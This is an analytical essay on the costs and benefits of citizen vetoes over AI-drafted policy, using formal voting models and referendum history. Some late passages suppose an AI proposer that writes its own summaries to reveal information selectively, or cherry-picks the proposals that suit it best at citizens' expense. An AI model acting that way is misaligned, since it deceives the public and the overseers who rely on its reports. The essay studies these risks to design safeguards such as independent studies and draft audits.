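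People also differ over which fallback they are comfortable with. Under the Antarctic Treaty, any government with voting rights can block a measure. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) compared 366 proposals made since 1991 to revise existing arrangements or create new ones. At the meeting where a proposal first appeared, governments adopted 80% of the revisions but only 38% of the new arrangements. When a revision fails, the older arrangement can stay in force, whereas a failed new measure may leave a site with no special protection. If every government saw that lack of protection as a serious loss, new measures should pass more easily than revisions. They may pass less often because they require more of governments, or because a government that dislikes restrictions is content to have none.

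### Decay and second chances

The harm from a wrongful rejection also depends on whether the proposal can be resubmitted. Suppose citizens reject a good proposal with probability 0.3 each time they vote on it, and the proposer resubmits it every year. The proposal passes at once with probability 0.7, one year late with probability 0.21, two years late with probability 0.063, and so on. The average delay is 0.3 divided by 0.7, or 0.43 years. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, also measure the loss from delay by the periods spent under the status quo before the parties agree.

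If the policy would have been useful for 20 years from the first vote, this delay loses about 2% of its benefit. If the proposal could never return, citizens would lose all 20 years with probability 0.3, an average loss of six years. If a new vote were allowed only every four years, the average delay would be about 1.7 years. With yearly votes, the average delay rises to one year when the probability of rejection is 0.5 and to nine years when it is 0.9.

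These figures assume that the fallback stays as good as it was. But flood walls deteriorate, and a levy fixed in dollars buys less each year. To deal with this, Oregon's legislature asked voters in 1989 to approve permanent tax bases for the 100 districts that still had to request a levy every year, with rates that could rise by up to 6% a year without a vote (Education Week, 1989).

Suppose that a proposal's advantage over a decaying fallback is one unit in the first year, two in the second, and so on, instead of staying at one unit a year. With a 0.3 chance of rejection and yearly resubmission, the average loss rises from 0.43 units to 0.61. If the proposal can't return, the average loss over 20 years rises from 6 units to 63. The harm from decay therefore depends heavily on how soon citizens can correct a rejection. Decay also lets the proposer get more from the vote. Once a fallback of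 3 has sunk to 2, the proposer can get 6 instead of 5, so a proposer who chooses the date of the vote may gain by waiting.

The Oregon votes of 1971 give a rough check on the calculation. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. The first vote failed in 38% of districts. If every later vote had failed at the same rate, the average district would have rejected 0.61 budgets before passing one. The actual average was 0.57. Because all these votes concerned the same year's budget, the delays were much shorter than in the yearly example.

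Administrators did not have to lower their proposals much to win those later votes. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same amount again and three asked for slightly more, although Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, had expected administrators to start high and come down. Ladha and colleagues also cite a Michigan district where a budget lost and then passed unchanged because more women with school-age children voted the second time.

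Another vote may well reverse a defeat caused by luck or low turnout, but it should not help a proposal that a settled majority dislikes. Letting proposals return reduces the harm from wrongful rejections, but it also lowers the catch rate for harmful proposals. If each vote independently has a 70% chance of rejecting a harmful proposal, the proposal has a 66% chance of passing within three attempts.

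## The arithmetic of a fallible veto as proposals improve

Tsebelis, and Romer and Rosenthal, mostly describe citizens who know which of two policies they prefer. When such citizens reject a proposal, they are right to, given what they want. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) instead consider organisations whose members all want the same thing but sometimes misjudge which projects will achieve it. Some of the projects are good and the rest would lose money. Each reviewer approves good projects more often than bad ones, but sometimes rejects a good project or approves a bad one.

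The same set-up puts a price on a citizen veto. Let *q* be the probability that a proposal would improve on the fallback policy, *G* the gain if it does, and *L* the loss if it turns out to be harmful. Let *s* be the catch rate and *f* the rate at which citizens wrongly reject good proposals. The veto prevents a loss of *L* whenever a harmful proposal comes up and citizens catch it, and it forgoes *G* whenever a good one comes up and they reject it. Compared with adopting every proposal automatically, the average value of the veto per proposal is

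(1 − *q*)*sL* − *qfG*.

Nobody has measured *s* and *f* for votes on AI-drafted policy. The table uses illustrative values of 0.7 for the catch rate and 0.3 for the wrongful rejection rate, and sets *G* at 1.

| Share of proposals that are good | Loss from a harmful one | Harm prevented | Benefit forgone | Value of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.27 | −0.20 |
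| 0.90 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.27 | +0.43 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.30 | −0.23 |

When *L* is 1, the veto goes from helpful to harmful as the share of good proposals rises from 60% to 90%, even though voters judge just as well as before. The average result per proposal still improves with the veto, from 0.30 to 0.60, but without it the average would have risen from 0.20 to 0.80.

### Break-even accuracy

The veto breaks even when the harm it prevents equals the benefit it forgoes. Setting the formula to zero and solving for *q* gives

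*q* = *sL* / (*sL* + *fG*).

If the share of good proposals is higher than this, automatic adoption does better. The next table keeps the catch rate at 0.7 and shows the break-even share for two rates of wrongful rejection.

| Loss from a harmful proposal, relative to the gain from a good one | Break-even if citizens wrongly reject 30% | Break-even if they wrongly reject 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70% | 87.5% |
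| 10 times | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| 100 times | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The size of the possible loss matters more than how well citizens judge. If a bad policy could do a hundred times as much harm as a good one does good, perhaps because nobody could undo it, even a clumsy veto is worth keeping until more than 99% of proposals are good. For ordinary changes to parking rules, the veto might stop being worth keeping at a much lower percentage.

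It would also be hard to know when a proposer had passed the higher thresholds. A hundred policies without a harmful one would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3%. That record would be enough to drop the veto where losses and gains are equal, but far from enough where losses are a hundred times larger.

The result depends on the fallback because *G* measures how much better the proposal is than whatever follows a rejection. In Oregon before 1987, a rejected school budget could mean closed schools, so a decent budget had a large *G*. If avoiding a shutdown tripled *G*, the break-even share in the first cell of the table would fall from 70% to 44%.

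These figures are all per proposal, and an AI system would probably produce more proposals as well as better ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, suppose a proposer went from 100 proposals a year, 10 of them harmful, to 300 a year, 15 of them harmful. At the error rates used above, citizens would let through 4.5 harmful proposals a year instead of 3, and would wrongly reject about 86 good ones instead of 27.

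### Improvements that voters can see

So far, *f* has stayed at 0.3 however good the proposals are, but voters will surely reject an excellent proposal less often than a marginal one. Suppose a proposal is worth *v* more than the fallback, and voters see *v* plus an error they all share, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Voters reject the proposal if it looks worse than the fallback, which happens when the error is below −*v*. The expected loss is then *v* multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −*v*/σ.

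All values in the table are in units of σ. The third column adds a status quo bias, so voters approve a proposal only if it looks at least one σ better than the fallback. In the last column, voters can't perceive quality at all and reject 30% of good proposals.

| True gain from the proposal | Expected loss, unbiased voters (chance of rejection) | Expected loss, biased voters (chance of rejection) | Expected loss, voters blind to quality |
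|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 (40%) | 0.19 (77%) | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 (23%) | 0.45 (60%) | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.16 (16%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.05 (2%) | 0.32 (16%) | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.004 (0.1%) | 0.07 (2%) | 0.90 |

Unbiased voters often reject tiny improvements but lose little by doing so, and they almost never reject very large ones. Their average loss from wrongful rejection peaks at about 0.17σ, when the proposal is worth about 0.75σ. If σ were worth $100 a year to the average household, that household's average loss would be at most about $17 a year per proposal. With the bias, the loss peaks at about 0.51σ, roughly three times as high, when the proposal is worth about 1.13σ, and then falls towards zero. For voters who can't see quality, the loss keeps growing as proposals improve.

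Real voters probably see part of the improvement. If they notice only half of a proposal's value, the peak loss doubles to 0.34σ and occurs when the proposal is worth 1.5σ. If they notice a tenth, the peak loss is 1.7σ, and the proposal has to be worth 7.5σ before the loss begins to fall. Voters can see the value of shorter waits at a clinic more easily than the value of a rule that makes a banking crisis less likely, so the same proposer could be past the peak in health policy and well short of it in financial regulation.

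The eventual decline in the loss also depends on σ staying constant. If better proposals were harder to judge, so that σ grew in proportion to *v*, the chance of rejection would never change and the loss would rise with every improvement, just as it does for voters who see none of the gain. So the loss eventually shrinks only if the visible part of the gain grows faster than voters' errors in judging it.

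The bias also reduces the harm from bad proposals. If a proposal would do 0.75σ of harm, unbiased voters would approve it 23% of the time and biased voters only 4% of the time. The average harm from such a proposal therefore falls from 0.17σ to 0.03σ.

### Large electorates and shared mistakes

Voters also make independent mistakes, which mostly cancel out in a large electorate. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, explained why in 1785. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if voters err independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of choosing the better of two options, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 58% of the time, a majority of 1,001 about 74%, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%.

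If the theorem applied to a citizen veto, a national electorate would reject nearly every harmful proposal and approve nearly every good one. Then *s* would be almost 1, *f* would be almost 0, and the veto's only significant drawback would be the time it takes. This is the best theoretical argument for trusting a citizen veto, but both of its premises are doubtful.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes but doesn't make their mistakes independent, because they have read the same reports, share the same concepts and live through the same events. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading and that others are wrong too.

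One way to keep the theorem is to apply it separately to each possible state of the evidence, because voters' mistakes may well be independent once the evidence they share is fixed. But then voters must be more likely right than wrong in every state, including the misleading ones, which is not believable. The encyclopedia describes a basic tension between independence and competence, since whatever makes one premise plausible makes the other implausible. A more modest theorem requires only that voters be well informed more often than badly informed. Larger groups still do better under it, but the chance that a huge majority is right rises only to the chance that the evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way. If the official summary that everyone relies on is misleading one time in five, a majority of fifty million voters will be wrong one time in five.

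The curve in the previous table therefore depends only on the error that voters share. For AI-drafted policy, that error could be large. If the same system writes both the proposal and the summary, or if most voters ask the same few chatbots for advice, a flaw in one source reaches nearly everybody. A panel of three hundred people who questioned several independent experts might judge better than an electorate of millions.

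Condorcet's other premise, competence, can fail in a way that matters particularly for a veto. Suppose each voter correctly rejects a harmful proposal 75% of the time but correctly approves a good one only 45% of the time. If half of all proposals are good, each voter is right 60% of the time. But a large electorate of these voters, with independent errors, will reject nearly every proposal, good or harmful, because a modest bias toward the status quo in each voter produces a near-certain "No" from the group. Adding voters improves decisions on both good and harmful proposals only if voters are right more than half the time about each kind.

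The theorem and the formula for the veto's value also assume that one option really is better. But some people will vote against a bypass because they live next to it, and they are not making a mistake. A study of California ballot propositions from 1986 to 2020, summarised in *Direct Democracy and Political Economy*, a collection of research abstracts, separated voters' concern for the common good from their position on a left-right scale. It estimated that 74% of voters gave significant weight to the common good. So a proposal that is better for everyone should win some votes from people who dislike its politics, though voters may still be wrong about which proposals serve the common good.

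### When harmful proposals become rare

Voters who reject every proposal that looks worse than the fallback ignore the proposer's record. Suppose that every proposal is worth either +1 or −1, that σ is 1, and that 90% of proposals are good. These voters catch 84% of harmful proposals but wrongly reject 16% of good ones, so their veto lowers the average outcome by 0.06 per proposal. If they rejected only proposals that looked worse than about −1.1, they would catch 46% of harmful proposals and wrongly reject fewer than 2% of good ones, and the veto would raise the average outcome by 0.03 per proposal.

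A veto would never leave voters worse off if they always set this threshold at the best level, apart from the time and delay, because they could approve everything. In this model, then, the veto does net harm only when voters' threshold is wrong for the proposals they are getting.

In some laboratory tasks, people do move their threshold as the thing they are looking for becomes rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. In many of these experiments, making targets rare raised the share that people missed from about 10% to 30% or 40%. Participants could still tell a target from a harmless object about as well as before, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. False alarms usually fell too. In terms of the veto, *s* and *f* both go down.

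The shift depends on feedback and is clearest when the experimenter tells participants after each image whether they were right. It disappeared in several search tasks without feedback, and it reversed in some tasks where people sort items into categories. As clear examples of a category became rare, people began to count borderline cases as members of it. If voters behaved like this, they would reject proposals for smaller and smaller faults as the proposals improved, and *f* would rise.

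These experiments are at best suggestive, because searching a picture is very different from judging a law. But voters clearly get worse feedback than the participants did. A policy's results take years to appear, and voters never see the results of a proposal they reject. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little.

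Voters can also relax the threshold too far. If the harmful tenth of proposals did ten times as much damage but looked no worse to voters, the veto would be worth 0.44 with the relaxed threshold of −1.1 and 0.70 with the original one. Voters would have to consider how bad the rare failures are as well as how rare.

Voters may also stop checking proposals, which is worse than relaxing their threshold because they can then no longer tell good proposals from harmful ones. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study people whose job is to correct an AI system's output. If the system is wrong one time in a hundred, careful checking improves on submitting its output unread at most one time in a hundred, so a reward for accuracy gives people very little reason to check. When pay rises in proportion to accuracy, keeping people at a given level of effort requires payments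 that grow at least as fast as the error rate shrinks, so halving the error rate at least doubles the payment. Yin and colleagues prove that more complicated payment rules can't fully escape this problem if they depend only on accuracy.

Their remedy is to plant deliberate mistakes and pay checkers a bonus for each one they correct. The motive to check then depends on how many mistakes the employer plants rather than how many the system makes. The organisers of a citizens' panel could mix a few proposals with known flaws in with the real ones, but a government could hardly put a deliberately bad law on a national ballot. Voters are also unpaid, and one vote almost never decides a referendum, so their motive to study a proposal is weak even before the proposals improve.

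### One more check in a line of checks

In most countries, a citizen veto would come after several other checks. A ministry, a cabinet, a parliamentary committee and one or two chambers might all have approved the proposal. Sah and Stiglitz compare two ways to arrange fallible reviewers. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve it, and a project rejected by one goes to the next. Hierarchies reject more good projects and accept fewer bad ones than polyarchies do.

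Vetoes applied in sequence form a hierarchy. The table shows what happens to 100 good and 100 harmful proposals in such a hierarchy, assuming that each check wrongly rejects 10% of the good proposals that reach it, catches 70% of the harmful ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| Number of checks | Good proposals that survive | Harmful proposals that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 |
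| 2 | 81 | 9 |
| 3 | 73 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 66 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 59 | 0.2 |

Each check looks quite accurate, but five of them together discard 41% of the good proposals. The later checks also add little protection. The fifth stops about 0.6% of the harmful proposals and about 6.6% of the good ones, so if both kinds were equally common, it would be worth having only if a harmful proposal did at least 12 times as much damage as a good one did good.

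In Tsebelis's theory, giving absorbed citizens a veto has no effect. But if citizens can make mistakes, it does have an effect, because they will sometimes reject a proposal that serves everyone's aims, including their own.

Earlier checks also reduce the value of a citizen veto by improving the proposals that reach citizens. Suppose the error rates are the original 0.7 and 0.3, gains and losses are equal, and 60% of proposals are good. A single check then adds 0.10 per proposal. Of the proposals that survive it, 78% are good, which is above the 70% at which a check with these error rates breaks even. A citizen veto as the second check would therefore lose about 0.04 per original proposal. People who estimate the value of a citizen veto from the quality of the AI system's raw drafts will overestimate it if a competent ministry or parliament has already rejected the worst ones.

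These effects are smaller if the checks share their mistakes. Five checks that always made the same mistakes would pass 90% of good proposals and 30% of harmful ones, just as one check does. The real figure for good proposals presumably lies between 59%, which assumes independent mistakes, and 90%. Shared mistakes make a large electorate less reliable, but they also make an extra veto both less harmful and less useful.

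Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, find that an organisation should have fewer levels of checks as its pool of projects improves, and conclude that for an extremely good pool "any scrutiny is entirely undesirable". With the error rates in the last table and equal gains and losses, the best number of checks is two when half of the proposals are good, one when 80% are, and none when 90% are. Sah and Stiglitz also find that a voting committee should require fewer votes for approval as the pool improves, which for a citizen veto would mean requiring more votes to block. Both results take the reviewers' error rates as fixed and count only the outcomes of projects and the cost of reviewing them, so they leave out the other reasons Pettit's citizens would have for wanting a veto.

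A second vote on a rejected proposal works like a polyarchy, because the proposal passes if it wins either vote. Under Sah and Stiglitz's test, it is better to let either reviewer approve if the projects that split the reviewers are worth having on average. With a catch rate of 0.7, a wrongful rejection rate of 0.3 and equal gains and losses, good and bad proposals are equally likely to split the reviewers, so a second vote helps only if more than half of all proposals are good. When 90% are good, a second vote reduces the veto's outcome cost from 0.20 to about 0.03 per proposal, ignoring the delay. When only 40% are good, it makes results worse because it gives too many harmful proposals another chance.

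The reduction from 0.20 to 0.03 depends on errors in the second vote being independent of errors in the first. If voters rejected a proposal because of a shared false belief that nobody has since corrected, they will probably reject it again.

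## Repeated proposals, learning and rational distrust

A proposer that loses a vote learns something about what citizens will accept, and citizens who know this may vote with the next proposal in mind. The earlier calculation for second votes left this out because it assumed that citizens always vote on whether they think the proposal on the ballot is good, even if they sometimes judge it wrongly.

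Repeating the vote doesn't by itself change the outcome if the proposer already knows what citizens want. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, explain a proof of this by the political scientist David Primo. Suppose again that the fallback for flood spending is 3, citizens want 4 and the proposer wants 8. At the last vote the law allows, the proposer offers 5 and citizens accept, just as they would in a single vote. At the vote before that, citizens who refuse can expect nothing better than 3, so they accept 5 then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier vote, so citizens can't gain by threatening to hold out. Primo shows that this is true even when the number of votes has no limit.

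### Refusing an acceptable offer

The result changes when the proposer is unsure what citizens want. Cameron and McCarty give an example that translates easily to the flood scale. The fallback is 0, the proposer wants 8, and citizens want either 2 or 4.8. Citizens who want 2 will accept nothing above 4. Citizens who want 4.8 would accept 8, because it is 3.2 points from their ideal and 0 is 4.8 points away. With a single vote, the proposer proposes 8 if citizens are at least as likely to want 4.8 as 2, and otherwise proposes 4.

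With two votes, the proposer may try 8 first and drop to 4 after a "No". Citizens who want 4.8 can anticipate this. They much prefer 4 to 8, so they have reason to refuse 8 even though they prefer it to the fallback. With these numbers, they would accept 8 only if the risk that the second vote never happens were at least 60%.

Such a veto is a wrongful rejection, but the citizens who cast it may benefit. It also complicates the case for letting proposals return. When resubmission is easy, citizens risk less by voting "No" tactically, so more proposals fail the first time.

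The best evidence that vetoes win concessions comes from American presidents. Charles Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, reports 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992. Presidents vetoed only about 2% of all bills, but as many as 20% of the very important ones when the other party controlled Congress. When Congress passed a vetoed bill again, it had made some concession in 80% of cases, according to adambrown.info's *Cameron*, a set of reading notes on the book. The figure does not show how many vetoes were tactical, because a president who sincerely disliked the first version would also have drawn concessions. It also does not show whether the final laws were better. Cameron regards the veto's overall effect on legislation as an open question, partly because there are no American presidents without a veto for comparison.

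Congress rarely returned to a less important bill after a veto, which Cameron attributes to limited time for debate. In his model, the more likely a bill is to come back, the more likely the president is to veto it and the less Congress concedes when the bill returns. An AI could redraft a proposal with almost no effort, though each new version would still need a place on the ballot. A legal limit on the number of votes would help, since citizens gain nothing by bluffing at the last one. In the model, final offers are tougher, but vetoes of important bills still become less common as the deadline approaches.

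Citizens might also refuse one policy to get better terms on later ones. Cameron and McCarty describe a model in which presidents veto bills to build a reputation for toughness, so Congress concedes more to new presidents than to those near the end of their terms. An AI system that put dozens of proposals a year to the same electorate would give citizens many later proposals to influence.

An electorate may not be able to bluff as a president can. A president decides alone, whereas a tactical "No" needs millions of people to hold out for the same reason, and each of them knows that one vote almost never changes the result. A proposer also learns more from a referendum than from a president's veto, because it sees the margin, the turnout and the results by district. A defeat by 51 to 49 suggests that a much smaller concession is needed than a defeat by 70 to 30 does.

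### Conceding quickly or holding firm

If citizens know that the proposer will lower its offer after every rejection, patient citizens will wait. Economists have long known that this can leave a seller with almost no bargaining power over a buyer. Ali and colleagues' study of repeated vetoes shows that a policy proposer can sometimes avoid this problem, because citizens can find an offer too small, whereas buyers always want a lower price.

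Their example has two possible kinds of citizens. On the flood scale, suppose the fallback is 0, the proposer's ideal is 8, and citizens want either 3 or 5. Citizens who want 3 will accept up to 6. Citizens who want 5 will accept 8 but prefer 6. A proposer that starts at 8 and is ready to come down will get about 6 from either kind, because citizens who want 5 will wait for the lower offer.

Suppose the proposer instead opens with an offer just under 2. Citizens who want 3 accept, because 2 is only one point from their ideal and the alternative is an offer of 8, which they would refuse. Citizens who want 5 reject it, because 2 is as far from their ideal as 8 is, and the proposer has set the offer slightly below 2 to make up for the delay in getting 8. The proposer learns from the rejection that citizens want 5. It then offers 8 and never comes down, and everyone believes it won't, because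 no citizens who want 3 are left to win over. Ali and colleagues call this move leapfrogging.

Leapfrogging is better for the proposer than conceding if the chance that citizens want 5 is above two-thirds. If the chance is three in four, leapfrogging gives an average policy of 6.5, compared with 6 from conceding. Citizens end up an average of 2.5 points from their ideal instead of 1.5. The loss falls on those who want 5, while those who want 3 are better off.

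When citizens' ideals can lie anywhere in a range, both patterns can be equilibria, in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. In one, the proposer concedes rapidly, and patient citizens get close to their ideal unless that ideal is extreme. In the other, the proposer does nearly as well as if it could commit in advance to a sequence of offers. The model doesn't determine which will occur, and Ali and colleagues suggest that it depends on norms. Letting the proposer try again after a veto could therefore strengthen either side.

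In practice, leapfrogging depends on the proposer interpreting a "No" correctly. Voters who reject a small increase in flood spending may want a large one or none at all. The proposer would need polls or interviews to tell these groups apart, and an AI that could hold thousands of conversations with voters might do this better than a ministry. The theory extends to majority voting only if every voter knows what all the others want and the proposer sees nothing except whether its offer passed, and a national referendum meets neither condition.

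### Voting twice on European treaties

Governments held second referendums on three European Union treaties within about sixteen months of voters rejecting them, and all three passed. The text of each treaty stayed the same, but governments added exemptions or promises alongside it.

| Treaty | First vote | What governments added | Second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht, in Denmark | June 1992: 50.7% No | Exemptions from the single currency, common defence, Union citizenship and parts of justice and police co-operation | May 1993: 56.7% Yes |
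| Nice, in Ireland | June 2001: 53.9% No | A declaration on Irish neutrality, and a bar in the constitution on joining a common EU defence | October 2002: 62.9% Yes |
| Lisbon, in Ireland | June 2008: 53.4% No | A promise that each country would keep a European commissioner, and guarantees on tax, neutrality, abortion, family and education | October 2009: 67.1% Yes |

The Danish case comes closest to Cameron's account. Many opponents had feared a political union that would take powers from the Danish state, and the exemptions dealt with those powers directly. The Socialist People's Party, which had campaigned for a "No", helped negotiate the exemptions and then supported a "Yes".

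The second vote on Nice seems to reflect a change in who voted more than a change of opinion. About 530,000 people voted "No" in 2001 and about 535,000 in 2002, while "Yes" votes doubled from about 450,000 to about 906,000. The new guarantee on neutrality may have brought out some of the additional "Yes" voters, but it seems to have converted few opponents. On Lisbon the "No" vote did fall, from about 862,000 to about 595,000. But a financial crisis had struck Ireland between the two votes, and many voters had come to see the EU as protection, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the guarantees.

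The polling evidence is also mixed. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, about four in ten "No" voters in 2001 said they had lacked information. In 2008 the most common reason for voting "No" was not knowing enough about the treaty (22%), ahead of wanting to protect Irish identity (12%). But 76% of "No" voters in 2008 also thought that their vote would let the government negotiate exceptions, and they were largely right. Tactical rejection requires this expectation, but the expectation does not prove that they voted "No" for that reason.

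Governments choose which votes to repeat, so three successes out of three are weak evidence of how repeat votes usually go. Governments can also avoid a repeat vote altogether. After the French and Dutch votes against the constitutional treaty, governments moved much of its content into the Lisbon treaty, and the two countries' parliaments ratified it without a referendum. A citizen veto can win concessions only if the proposer has no other way to enact the policy.

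### Choosing what voters learn

If citizens reject many proposals because they lack information, a proposer will want to supply some, but not necessarily all of it. Kim and colleagues examine a proposer that can commission a study of what would suit citizens and decide in advance how much the study will reveal. If citizens are sure to want some change in the proposer's direction, the proposer does best by revealing nothing and offering the largest change they would accept on average. If they might want a change in the opposite direction, the proposer may gain by revealing a little.

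Suppose the fallback is 4, the proposer wants 8, and the best level for citizens is unknown to everyone but equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. Without a study, citizens expect it to be 4 and refuse any increase. If citizens learn the exact level from a study after the proposer has made its offer, the proposer does best by offering about 6.7, which passes one time in three.

Now suppose that the study reveals only whether the best level is above 2.7. It is above 2.7 two times in three, and citizens who hear this expect the best level to be about 5.3 and accept 6.7. The same proposal passes twice as often, but in half of the cases where it passes, citizens who knew the exact level would have refused it.

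The study in this example contains no false statement, and the citizens understand exactly what it leaves out. Real voters often won't notice what is missing, which would make selective information even more effective. An AI system that both drafted a policy and wrote its official summary would be well placed to use selective information. Voters can protect themselves by having someone other than the proposer decide which questions the study must answer.

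### When a good proposal looks suspicious

A proposer can mislead citizens through its choice of proposal, as well as through what a summary omits. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) considers a proposer that knows which policies are workable and puts one of them to a vote. Citizens can't see the alternatives and often can't evaluate the proposal either, so they have to ask why the proposer picked it.

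In the authors' main example, a policy is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to citizens, so both benefit when *x* is below 2. Values of *x* follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so about 86% of workable policies benefit both sides, and citizens would be right to approve one drawn at random.

If citizens never checked, the proposer would always choose the policy with the highest *x* rather than drawing one at random. The highest *x* averages 1.83 with three policies and 2.08 with four. With four or more, the proposer's choice would on average leave citizens worse off than the status quo, so citizens who could never check would reject every proposal.

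Now suppose there are eight workable policies and a 1 in 4 chance that citizens can evaluate the proposal, in which case they approve it exactly when it benefits them. If citizens who can't evaluate it always approved, the proposer would propose a harmful policy whenever its favourite was worth at least a third more to it than the best policy that benefits both sides. This would happen often enough to make approval a mistake. If they always refused, the proposer would have no reason to propose anything harmful, so refusal would be a mistake. In the only equilibrium, uninformed citizens approve about 17% of the time, and the proposer proposes a harmful policy only when its favourite is worth at least about three times as much to it as the best shared policy.

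In this equilibrium, 84% of proposals benefit both sides, but only 34% pass. Informed citizens approve all the mutually beneficial proposals, which accounts for 21% of all cases (0.25 × 0.84). Approvals by uninformed citizens add about 13% (0.75 × 0.17).

Unlike voters who misjudge a proposal, uninformed citizens make no error when they reject policies that are beneficial 84% of the time. The proposer picks the shared policy that suits it best, so citizens usually gain little, whereas a harmful proposal can leave them much worse off. Uninformed citizens are indifferent between "Yes" and "No" in equilibrium, so the average loss from a harmful proposal must be about five times the average gain from a good one.

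The next table compares the average gains over the status quo under four arrangements. The figures without a veto follow from the example's assumptions.

| Arrangement | Proposer's gain | Citizens' gain |
|---|---|---|
| No veto, and the proposer chooses | 2.72 | −0.72 |
| Citizen veto, and the proposer chooses | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Citizen veto, and the proposer can bind itself to offer only policies that help both sides | 1.47 | 0.53 |
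| Citizen veto, and a lottery chooses among the eight policies | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The veto reduces the combined gain by about two thirds, from 2 to 0.68. Citizens are still better off with the veto, because they would lose without it. They do best when a lottery makes the choice, and the proposer also prefers a lottery to choosing for itself and facing distrust.

### Why more options can make things worse

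Adding a workable policy makes it more likely that at least one policy will help both the proposer and citizens. It also makes the proposer's favourite policy more tempting and lets the proposer find a policy that helps both sides while leaving citizens with less. As the number of policies in the example grows, the share of beneficial proposals approaches 100%, but the approval rate falls towards 25%, the chance that citizens are informed, and citizens' average gain falls towards zero.

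The damage depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. Ali and colleagues compare the proposer's best possible policy with its best shared one. In the example, the first can be better by any amount. If it were instead worth at most 50% more to the proposer, uninformed citizens would approve about two-thirds of the time, given a very large number of policies and the same 1 in 4 chance of an informed decision. If it were worth at most 10% more, they would always approve, so a small conflict of interest may do no damage.

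The paper then lets the proposer search for policies over time and finds a "productivity paradox", in which faster search can leave both sides worse off. In one case, workable policies turn up at an average rate of three a year, and both sides value a gain a year from now at about 37% of the same gain today. Holding out for a better policy isn't worthwhile for the proposer, so it proposes an early one that is decent for both sides, and citizens approve it without checking. If the rate doubles to six a year, the proposer could pass over policies that modestly benefit both sides and wait for something better for itself. Citizens know this and start to reject some proposals, and the proposer's average gain falls by 44% and the citizens' by 35%. Faster search does not always hurt citizens, since over some range of speeds they receive the same mix of proposals sooner. But the paradox suggests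 that the outcome cost of a citizen veto could rise as the proposer becomes more capable, even if citizens reason perfectly.

All of this is theory, illustrated by the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles and the British Parliament's three rejections of Theresa May's Brexit deal. Opponents in both cases did suspect hidden motives, but they also had many open objections to the terms, so we can't tell how much the suspicion mattered.

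### Ways out of the trap

If citizens were more likely to be informed, more proposals would pass. In the example with eight policies, raising the chance from a quarter to a half would double the approval rate to about 67%, but the proposer would behave no better than before. Uninformed citizens could approve more often because, with a greater risk of detection, fewer refusals would be needed to deter the proposer from misbehaving. Once the chance reached about two-thirds, uninformed citizens would approve everything, and any further increase would help citizens and make the proposer worse off. A self-interested proposer would therefore stop paying for public education at about that point.

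The model has one decision-maker, so a 1 in 4 chance that citizens are informed is different from a quarter of voters being informed. In a referendum where only a quarter of voters understood the proposal, the rest would usually decide the result. The relevant probability is the chance that a majority gets a reliable verdict. A citizens' panel with independent experts could raise that chance with fewer resources than trying to teach everyone, provided its findings reached most voters.

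A binding promise would also help, if citizens could verify it. But a proposer free to write its own promise would not always commit to offering only policies that help both sides. If many policies were available and the risk of detection was low, it would do better to promise a mixture with just enough good proposals for uninformed citizens to keep approving. Citizens could gain from a promise of their own, such as to refuse a fixed share of the proposals they can't evaluate, but an electorate has no way to make one.

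Citizens could also demand a choice of several policies. This works when the list is long compared with the number of workable policies, because the proposer then has to include some that it likes less. A short list can backfire, because the proposer can include one good policy to satisfy informed citizens and fill the remaining places with its favourites, so that uninformed citizens would probably pick a bad one. In the example, a list of two works well when there are up to six workable policies. When there are eight, uninformed citizens reject both options, and approval falls from about a third to about a quarter. When the number of policies is large, the list has to contain at least 37% of them to work. Citizens would find that hard to enforce, because an AI system can write many versions of the same idea.

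### An AI as the proposer

The assumption that there are many workable policies fits an AI proposer well, since an AI would be good at finding and drafting alternatives. The assumption that citizens often can't check the result is also plausible for technical subjects. However, voters in the model see nothing of the proposal, while real voters see at least its text and who supports it.

The assumption that citizens can't see the alternatives is less likely to hold. A minister's discarded ideas may go unrecorded, but a government could require an AI system to keep every draft it considered, with its scores. Auditors could then look for shared policies that the system had passed over. The record would help only if it included the drafts that officials rejected, because otherwise officials could cherry-pick among the drafts themselves.

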